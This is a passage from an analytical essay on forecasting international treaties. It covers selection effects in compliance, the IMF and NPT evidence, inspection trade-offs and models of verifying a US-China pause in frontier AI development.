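| in the world | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| that join | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| that join and comply | 30.4 | 6 | 36.4 |
| that join but would have held back anyway | 28.8 | 2.4 | 31.2 |

Of the 44 members, 36.4 comply, or 83%. If all 100 states had joined, 38 restrained and 30 tempted states would have complied, or 68%. A forecaster who applied the rate for all states to the members would therefore underestimate their compliance by 15 percentage points.

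However, 31.2 of the 44 members, or 71%, would have held back without any treaty. The treaty accounts for only the remaining 12 percentage points. If every state had joined, its effect would have been 20 points. The effect is smaller among members because nearly three quarters of them are restrained, and the treaty adds only 5 points to a restrained state's chance of holding back, compared with 30 for a tempted state.

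Comparing members with outsiders is even more misleading. Of the 56 states outside the treaty, 30% (16.8) hold back. An observer who saw 83% of members and 30% of outsiders holding back might credit the treaty with the whole 53-point gap, although 41 of those points come from differences that existed before anyone signed.

The gap between the compliance rate and the treaty effect widens as the membership becomes more selective. If only 5% of tempted states joined, and nothing else changed, compliance would rise to 91% and the treaty effect would fall to 7 points. If only restrained states joined, compliance would be 95% and the effect would be 5 points.

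Nobody can observe the last row of the table for a real treaty, because there is no record of what a member state would have done if it hadn't joined. Researchers have to estimate it, and they have argued for decades about how to do so.

### Is high compliance good news?

The optimistic side of the argument draws heavily on two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally tend to keep their treaties. Governments have limited time for decisions and don't keep recalculating whether each promise still serves their interests. Once a treaty is in force, officials treat compliance as normal, and anyone who proposes breaking the treaty has to persuade the rest. When states do fall short, they often have not deliberately chosen to cheat.

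In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes adopted the working assumption that states tend to comply with their treaty obligations. They did not claim to have measured this tendency, and they thought no statistic could establish how often states comply in general. They asked, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They chose the assumption because it helps people who are trying to improve compliance. That is a sensible reason for a diplomat, but it gives a forecaster no number to use. They expected compliance partly because a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, which is a selection effect.

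Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high and that states had achieved it with little enforcement, but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. High compliance may likewise reflect undemanding treaties, because governments choose what they commit to and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

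A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the values they chose, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of ending it forever can't prevent cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Without enforcement, states would therefore sign shallow treaties and comply with them almost perfectly.

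The evidence comes from American arms control agreements since 1945 and some prominent trade and environmental treaties. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, apart from those the Soviet Union was already building. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which restricts them. Commitments did become deeper in world trade, and there governments also made it easier to punish violators.

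This evidence is limited because Downs and colleagues picked prominent cases rather than a systematic sample. They also admit that their measure of depth is crude, because it uses the situation at signing or the previous trend to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. They found three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut warheads by 40%. They doubted that these treaties were as deep as they looked, since the political system that would have kept building the weapons was disappearing. That may be right, but the earliest of the three, on intermediate-range missiles, dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If sceptics can always attribute the cuts to a change in what states wanted, no case could show them that a deep treaty worked.

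They concede that their argument fails if situations that reward cheating are much rarer than game theorists assume. In some situations, a state has no reason to cheat as long as the others cooperate, so a treaty can change a great deal without much enforcement. Whether a race to build advanced AI is one of these situations matters for how much a treaty between the United States and China would change.

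The whaling treaties show that a high compliance rate doesn't mean a treaty is working. Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that, for most of the treaties' history, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Chayes and Chayes note that members complied fully while the whale population crashed. Even that compliance was partly false, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures. A compute cap would resemble those quotas if it were set above anything that American or Chinese developers planned to use. Compliance can also be accidental. After the Soviet Union broke up, economic collapse brought its former republics into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, and a slump in AI investment could likewise bring developers under a compute cap until investment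 recovered.

### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Political scientists have tested the selection argument most directly on a rule about currency. A country that accepts Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. Countries accept it at different times and can't formally withdraw, and the IMF records which countries impose restrictions, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after acceptance. Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other countries with similar measured characteristics.

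von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signature. During those years they already behaved like signatories, once other measured factors were taken into account. The IMF's own practice helps to explain this, since it usually urged countries to remove their restrictions first and to sign afterwards.

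A government's commitment to open markets, for example, might lead it both to sign and to comply, but nobody records that commitment, so controlling for measured characteristics can't remove its influence. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together. The first predicts which countries sign, and the other two predict restrictions among signatories and among non-signatories. The model allows the unexplained part of the decision to sign to be correlated with the unexplained part of the decision to restrict. If countries that sign for unmeasured reasons also comply for unmeasured reasons, the model attributes that compliance to a hidden common factor and estimates a smaller effect for the treaty.

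The correlation was strong among signatories and uncertain among non-signatories. With the correction for selection, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points for a country in its first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein attributed between 31% and 95% of the uncorrected effect to selection, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions. On this account, the treaty mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because becoming eligible is demanding enough to deter them. Investors can therefore learn something from a signature even if it constrains the country little afterwards.

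In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that treaties screen members but argued that they can also constrain them. A government may sign in good faith, meet an unexpected crisis and keep its promise because the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. They also argued that reforms made before signature can be part of the treaty's effect if a government made them to qualify. Chayes and Chayes had made the related point that governments sometimes discover their interests during negotiations. A method that treats all early reform as selection would miss these effects.

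Simmons and Hopkins objected that von Stein's model assumes a particular bell-shaped distribution for the hidden factors, which nobody can check. They also showed that the model cannot settle on correct estimates, even with unlimited data, because it includes a variable marking the years after signature, which identifies signatories perfectly. When they removed the correction for hidden factors and changed nothing else, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points for countries that had just had restrictions, and from 12.9 to 16.4 for those one year further on. Selection on hidden factors thus explained only about 4 points of the gap between the two studies. Most of the gap came from other choices, such as how to account for time.

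The study's own estimate used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. The study divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year. It matched between 42 and 47 of these to periods with the same number of years of restrictions before signature and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, it compared the countries' openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and by 24.2 percentage points in the year after.

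Those figures look close to Simmons's original result, but the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the interval for the first just includes zero. Matching also assumes that the paired countries don't differ in any important way that the researchers failed to measure, which is the problem von Stein set out to solve. The matched signatories also seem unusual. In the one matched set that Simmons and Hopkins describe, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signature, whereas von Stein found a much larger fall among signatories as a whole. Many countries that reformed early must have been left out because they had no match. The treaty may well have had a large effect on countries that signed before making most of their reforms and a small effect on the rest.

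The two sides also estimated effects for different populations. Von Stein's 10-point figure is the effect that signing would have had on the average non-signatory. Simmons and Hopkins used the same model for the average signatory and got 14 points. In the invented example, the effect is instead larger for outsiders, whose behaviour the treaty would change by 26 points, compared with 12 for members. Tempted states have more room to improve, but they may also ignore a treaty they have been pushed into, so bringing in reluctant states won't necessarily increase the effect.

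The exchange provides no reliable number to apply to AI. Simmons and Hopkins give good reasons to distrust von Stein's near-zero estimate, but their own method could still be crediting the treaty with compliance that came from states' unmeasured good intentions. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons calls the available methods for handling selection "highly imperfect". A training run would also be much easier to hide than a restriction on paying for imports, which every importer would notice.

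### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is closer in subject to an AI treaty, and its record looks excellent. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Four United Nations members never joined: India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

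The contrast is as unreliable as the 53-point gap in the invented example. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs, so its restraint, like that of the IMF's early reformers, began before it joined. Raustiala notes that the treaty required many other members to do only what they were already doing. Argentine critics at the time called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

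In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 quantitative studies of the NPT's effect on nuclear proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. These results lean slightly toward the treaty having an effect, because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb that a study could easily miss a real effect. But the studies draw on much the same history, so they aren't 13 independent tests.

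Fuhrmann and Lupu used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each state was to take on such commitments. After allowing for this, they found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This method improves on a plain comparison of members and non-members. Its main weakness is that a government can be generally willing to join treaties and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour, or avoid treaties and have no use for a bomb.

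Comparing members with outsiders can also understate a treaty's effect. Simmons observes that states that never ratify a treaty may still absorb its norms. NPT members also restrict exports of nuclear technology, which slows down countries outside the treaty and narrows the gap between the two groups. The more effectively an AI treaty cut off outsiders' supply of chips, the less they would differ from its members, and the more the comparison would understate the treaty's effect.

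### Do inspections keep cheats out?

Simmons's review distinguishes two kinds of burden that a treaty can impose. Those that a state bears before joining screen out governments that don't mean to comply, and those that follow a violation give members a reason to keep complying. Inspections could do both. A government planning a secret project may stay out of a treaty that would expose the project, and one that has already joined may give up its project for fear of discovery.

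The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and failed to screen out states that intended to cheat. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 while expanding a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. If a cheat gives up so little by joining, we can infer hardly anything about a state from its signature. In the invented example, if tempted states joined at a rate of 70% instead of 20%, restrained states would make up 43% of the members, barely more than their 40% share of all states.

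The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA wrote after missing Iraq's nuclear programme, is far more intrusive than its standard safeguards, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. Some states' decisions about joining fit the screening theory well. Iran never ratified the protocol. Syria had no protocol in force when it secretly built a facility that Israel bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Libya signed in 2004, a few months after it renounced its weapons programme.

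Some states stay out for other reasons. Brazil has long refused to sign, partly to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT. Neither refusal shows that the country is hiding a bomb. In the invented example, one outsider in seven is restrained, and the real share could be much higher. Many of the states that did ratify have no nuclear industry, so the inspections barely affect them and their acceptance is very weak evidence. The useful evidence comes from the few states that could build a weapon and might want one.

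South Korea, for example, brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in 2004. While preparing the fuller declaration that the protocol requires, it told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. The prospect of inspections had not stopped South Korea from joining, despite this undeclared work, and it seems to have prompted the disclosure.

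The Biological Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol are also hard to compare because they cover different weapons, they come from different decades, and a biological laboratory is much easier to disguise than a reactor. Following a single government across several treaties removes some of these differences. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty, which had no inspections, and cheated. In the test ban talks of 1963, it refused the number of inspections that the United States wanted. This fits the screening theory, although Soviet leaders also had an honest reason to fear that inspectors would spy. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at its missile sites and then destroyed the missiles as agreed, while its biological weapons programme continued.

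The Soviet government was restrained about one weapon while it was tempted by another. The labels in the example describe a state's attitude to a particular rule, and that attitude depends partly on the chance of getting caught. A clean record under the chemical or nuclear treaties is therefore weak evidence that a government would respect a limit on AI training.

### Cover, pressure and changes of government

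Some states join a treaty because membership helps them cheat, contrary to the screening theory's assumption that states join because they are willing to comply. Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its membership later gave it access to foreign nuclear technology and a respectable explanation for buying it. A government might join an AI treaty for the same reason if only members could buy advanced chips.

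Other states join under pressure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. The convention has an inspectorate, and members can demand inspections at short notice. Syria handed over a large declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Heavy American pressure produced a better result in South Korea, which ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up a secret weapons programme over the next few years. In both cases, the effect of the treaty is hard to separate from that of the threats behind it. If the United States would have ended the South Korean programme without the treaty, the treaty had little effect, even though compliance was good.

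A state can also join in good faith and change afterwards. Inspections can screen the government that signs but not its successors. Libya's king signed the NPT in 1968. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew him the next year, ratified the treaty in 1975 and spent much of the following three decades seeking a bomb. Iran ratified in 1970 under the Shah, nine years before the revolution.

These histories can produce the same compliance rate but very different treaty effects. Suppose the 12 tempted members of the invented treaty joined purely for cover and behave as they would have outside, so only 20% of them comply. Compliance across all 44 members falls from 83% to 75%, and the treaty effect falls from 12 points to 4. Suppose instead that everyone joined as in the original example, but changes of government later turn 8 of the 32 restrained members into tempted ones. Compliance again falls to 75%, but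 the treaty effect rises to 16 points because there are now more tempted members for the treaty to deter.

The second result assumes that the treaty restrains a new government as well as it restrains a state that was tempted when it joined. Gaddafi's record is a reason not to take this for granted. Still, the result means that a treaty can have almost no effect when states sign it and be worth having anyway, if it puts in place inspectors and habits of disclosure that a later government finds hard to remove.

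### When only two states matter

These patterns all describe large groups of states, but a treaty on AI training depends mainly on the United States and China. A pattern across 190 states is weak evidence of whether both would join, because most of the 190 have no frontier AI developer and would give up nothing. If 44% of states join a treaty, that doesn't mean China has a 44% chance of joining.

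The United States and China both have an Additional Protocol in force, but as recognised nuclear powers, neither has to open its weapons sites to the IAEA. Counting them among the states that accept intrusive nuclear inspections can therefore mislead. Their conduct when they had more to lose is better evidence of their willingness to be inspected. The United States has let Soviet and Russian inspectors into its missile bases in exchange for access to theirs. China has admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention but has never accepted a treaty that opens its nuclear arsenal to inspection.

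A forecaster can still use the example's percentages as probabilities for each country, but then has to decide how strongly the two governments' attitudes are correlated. The table shows two extreme cases, using the same invented numbers. In the first, the two countries' attitudes are independent. In the second, both countries are restrained or both are tempted. Once their attitudes are fixed, each country joins, complies or holds back independently of the other.

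| | Unrelated attitudes | Shared attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 19% | 28% |
| Both comply, given that both join | 68% | 85% |
| Both would have held back anyway, given that both join | 50% | 74% |
| Treaty effect | 18 points | 10 points |

The treaty needs both countries to comply. If their attitudes are unrelated, the 83% compliance rate for a single member becomes 68% for the pair. A shared attitude raises both adoption and compliance, which raises the chained estimate, but it also makes it more likely that both countries would have held back without the treaty. Data on 190 states can't show which case is closer to the truth.

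The table also leaves out how each government reacts to the other. A country can remove its currency restrictions whatever its neighbours do, but a government may refuse to limit AI training only because it expects its rival to go ahead, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Suppose two states in such a dilemma would certainly race without a treaty, and each has a 92% chance (an invented figure) of complying with one. Both would comply 85% of the time, as in the table's second column, but the treaty effect would be 85 percentage points instead of 10.

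The same compliance rate could come from a treaty that changed almost nothing or from one that stopped a race. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to estimate what each government would do if it were sure the other was holding back, and if it were sure the other was not. Treasury Secretary Bessent addressed the second case when he said that the United States could not pause because China would not, but neither government has yet had to say what it would do in the first.

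## When strengthening one link weakens another

Most proposals for an AI treaty rely on inspections to check that rivals are holding back. Inspections help detect and deter cheating, but they also cost money and can expose secrets, and either drawback may keep a state from joining. A clause that raises detection and compliance can therefore lower adoption.

This negative dependence arises when negotiators replace one treaty text with another, because a change that makes adoption more likely, such as weaker inspections, makes compliance less likely. A forecaster who doesn't yet know how strict the inspections will be should therefore treat ratification as some evidence that they are weak. Under any single text, adoption and compliance may still rise together, for instance because inspections screen out states that plan to cheat.

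### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, because inspectors would see too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they consider this incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

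In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter secret arming, which sets a minimum level of transparency. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, the monitoring state will do better by breaking the deal and using the information, so transparency also has a maximum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal with inspections can work.

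If inspections gave away nothing of military use, the two states in the model could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have by arming without a deal, and keeping the deal would save both sides the expense of arming.

How badly the two limits conflict depends on the weapon and on what else is at the site. Between the world wars, battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them, and the great powers limited large warships without inspections. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have monitored that. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down.

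Iraq is the most instructive case for a forecaster because its obstruction of inspectors was poor evidence of a hidden weapons programme. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it must be hiding weapons. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him, which had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Brazil's and Egypt's refusal of the Additional Protocol was also poor evidence of a hidden weapons programme.

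Negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict by limiting what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. In talks on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States instead proposed access to a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both governments came to see the risk as mild, and they signed.

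Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often secrecy prevents a deal. The arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures how important the races were, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The missile treaty is also ambiguous evidence, because the Soviet leadership changed its mind about its military's objections at about the time the inspections became less intrusive.

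A very large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but its chips, like aircraft, can be switched between uses, serving customers one week and training a forbidden model the next. Enforcing a treaty therefore requires checking what the chips are doing, in a building that also holds a company's models, code and data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, and propose methods that would keep it confidential, such as devices that compare the traffic between chips with what the operator has declared. But they expect a determined government could get round the hardware methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

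Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology, but that governments may find such access politically difficult. The conflict between transparency and security is therefore likely to be worst under a treaty signed soon, when inspectors would have to rely on the methods that reveal the most. Research on confidential verification could raise both detection and adoption. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this kind of benefit from automated checks, which would cost less to run and let permitted work continue. They studied only technical feasibility, so they have no evidence of how governments would respond.

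### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Many political scientists assume that deeper treaties attract less participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted each one's ratifications up to 2006, adjusting for its subject and how long it had been open for ratification.

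Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring and for enforcement made no statistically significant difference, and both estimates were slightly positive, at about 6%. Treaties with a procedure to settle disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those with technical or financial help open to all members had 79% more.

The result for monitoring offers limited reassurance. Its standard error is large enough that the true effect could plausibly range from 22% fewer ratifications to 43% more. Bernauer and colleagues can't rule out that many of the monitoring provisions exist only on paper. They also studied only treaties that had survived negotiation, so counting ratifications won't reveal the effect if governments that dislike inspectors remove them from the draft, as happened in the 1963 test ban talks. Inspectors who measure pollution also seldom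 learn much that would help in a war.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a large group of states faces a trade-off between breadth and depth in its first trade agreement because the states' preferences differ widely. They expect the trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties followed the same pattern, the first one would be the hardest to make both broad and demanding.

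*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) traces the conflict between wide membership and strict limits to the assumption that every member must accept the same rule. If eleven states vote on a single pollution limit, the state in the middle decides, so admitting reluctant states loosens the limit for everyone. In Gilligan's model, the treaty can set a different limit for each member, and the conflict disappears.

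In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5. Including the fifth lowers it to about 2.2, even though the fifth cuts its own pollution by only a third. The other four then emit a combined 0.8 units instead of 1.5, because the fifth state's reduction makes deeper cuts worthwhile for them. The fifth state would still prefer to stay out and enjoy the cleaner air. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts, which real treaties seldom require.

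This solution works poorly for a compute cap. Pollution adds up, so tight limits for some countries can offset a loose limit for another. But if the danger comes from a single model above a certain capability, a country with a looser limit could build it, and restraint elsewhere would not offset that. Negotiators could more freely vary other terms, such as who pays for the inspections or which country receives help with them.

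The economist Barrett came to a more pessimistic conclusion by studying free riders, countries that benefit from a treaty without joining it. No court can force a state to join or to stay, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, illustrates Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country has a net benefit of 3,800 (in arbitrary units) without a treaty, and would have 20,000 if all ten cooperated fully.

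Yet the treaty stops growing at three members. Each member gets 4,600, while each of the seven outsiders gets 6,200 because it benefits from the members' cuts without making extra cuts itself. An outsider that joined would get only 5,600, so none wants to. The treaty raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200 out of a possible 200,000, which is only about 12% of the available gain.

The treaty stays small because members can punish a departure only by cutting their own pollution less, and when many countries are involved, one departure gives them little reason to change their cuts much. This weak punishment can hold a large membership together only if countries have little to gain from free riding. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that these treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International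 Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) added that about 200 countries can sustain cooperation only when the gains from it are small. Countries would therefore adopt a treaty most widely where an effective one mattered least.

This result is a serious warning for a worldwide AI treaty but applies less to one that depends on two countries. Barrett also found that a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation, and in the FAO's example, both countries would sign if there were only two. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could also punish outsiders much more severely than the members of a pollution treaty can. Other theorists are more optimistic even about large groups. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that if governments care enough about the future, an efficient agreement that includes every country can last. *A dynamic analysis of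 international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that membership can grow large when members cooperate only partially, but these broad agreements are shallow and short-lived. The disagreement is largely about how patient governments are and how severely they can punish a defector, and a forecaster has to judge both for each treaty.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much states will pay for

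Even if inspections exposed no secrets, states might find them too expensive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when the expense would prevent a pause in frontier AI development. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. A discovery is timely if it comes within the response window, the period in which the other country can act before the secret advance becomes decisive.

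Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan chose the values behind these payoffs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. Each country's payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

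If inspectors expose a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1.0. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2. A country prefers to keep pausing if cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 it gets from pausing, which requires p to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

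This chance determines how much monitoring is needed. If findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the deterrence minimum, the rate that gives a 32% chance, is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The participation maximum comes from the cost. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing. A country will therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month, because with any more it would be better off racing. With T for the payoff from a successful secret advance, C for pausing together, R for racing and k for the cost per unit of monitoring, the treaty is feasible if:

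ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ k

If the countries differ, the higher of their two minimums must not exceed the lower of their two maximums. In the example, 0.032 is below 0.056, so a pause is feasible at the start.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that reasons as the model assumes. But a government that tried to break out anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than Gan supposes, would succeed 68% of the time. A forecaster could reasonably give such a treaty a high probability of compliance and a low probability of detection.

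In this example, the countries would not join a treaty with much better detection either. At the participation maximum, the same formula gives a 49% chance of a timely discovery within 12 months. An 80% chance would require about 0.134 findings a month, more than twice what either country would accept.

The feasible range also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that the countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later can therefore catch up with the leader's frozen models faster. The response window falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. As the window shortens, inspectors have to find violations sooner, so the deterrence minimum rises. The minimum reaches the participation maximum at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. At month 24, deterrence would require 0.067 findings a month, and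 both countries would rather race than accept that rate.

Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the participation maximum and keeps the pause feasible through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because the pause is due to end at month 36 and the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost makes the pause infeasible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, the feasible period ends at month 10.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research extends it to month 25.5 by making the pause more valuable.

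A follower can catch up sooner if its computing power is closer to the leader's. One that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could do so in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would accept at the baseline cost.

Gan presents these dates as illustrations, and they change a great deal with the inputs. In the scenario behind the technical half of the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. With that scenario's risks in place of the milder ones above, the pause is feasible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. If a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is feasible for only the first few days, because the countries have less to gain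 from pausing.

The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken is decisive, although in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Meeting the condition shows only that a pause is possible, since both countries could still race if each expects the other to.

The most important omission for an actual treaty is the harm that transparency can do to a country's security. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman count only the secrets it exposes, because they consider those resources negligible beside the cost of arming. In a rough calculation that combines the two, the cost of monitoring at the start of Gan's pause could rise by about 74% before the maximum fell below the minimum. No agreement could begin if each unit of monitoring also exposed secrets worth more than about 74% of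 that unit's original cost to the country under inspection.

### Layers of verification are not independent

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

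If each of six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure) and their misses were independent, all six would miss it 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of the time, giving a 95% chance of detection. But the misses may not be independent, because whistleblowing and interviews both rely on the accomplices to a violation. In Baker and colleagues' comparison of the layers, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether they can lie undetected. Accomplices who are unwilling to report a violation will probably also try to hide it in an interview, so the two layers may fail together, like the two pumps with a shared fault.

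A bigger problem is that a government, unlike a failing pump, can look for the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to find. Suppose there are three kinds, and all the layers together would catch 90% of the first, 90% of the second and 30% of the third (these numbers are also invented). If governments picked among them at random, inspectors would catch 70% of violations. If governments knew which kind was hardest to find and chose it, inspectors would catch 30%, even if one of the 90% rates were raised to 99%.

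Layers that watch for the same kind of violation back one another up, since only one has to work, but every kind of violation has to be covered. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide the work into tasks that are all required. An agreement has to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of detection from the weakest of these tasks. That may be somewhat too pessimistic if governments don't know which task is weakest, and inspectors can help by keeping their methods unpredictable and strengthening whatever is weakest.

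Deterrence also changes which violations inspectors face. Suppose a government that cheats would have a 90% chance of getting caught in half of the futures with a treaty and a 20% chance in the other half, for an average of 55%. If the government knows its chance of getting caught and cheats only when it is 20%, inspectors will catch just 20% of actual violations. The rules then hold up in the 50% of treaty futures in which the government complies and the 10% in which it cheats and gets caught, or 60% in total. Using the 55% average for detection would give 77.5%, which is too high because good inspections have already deterred the governments that were easiest to catch.

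### Mixing two treaties in one estimate

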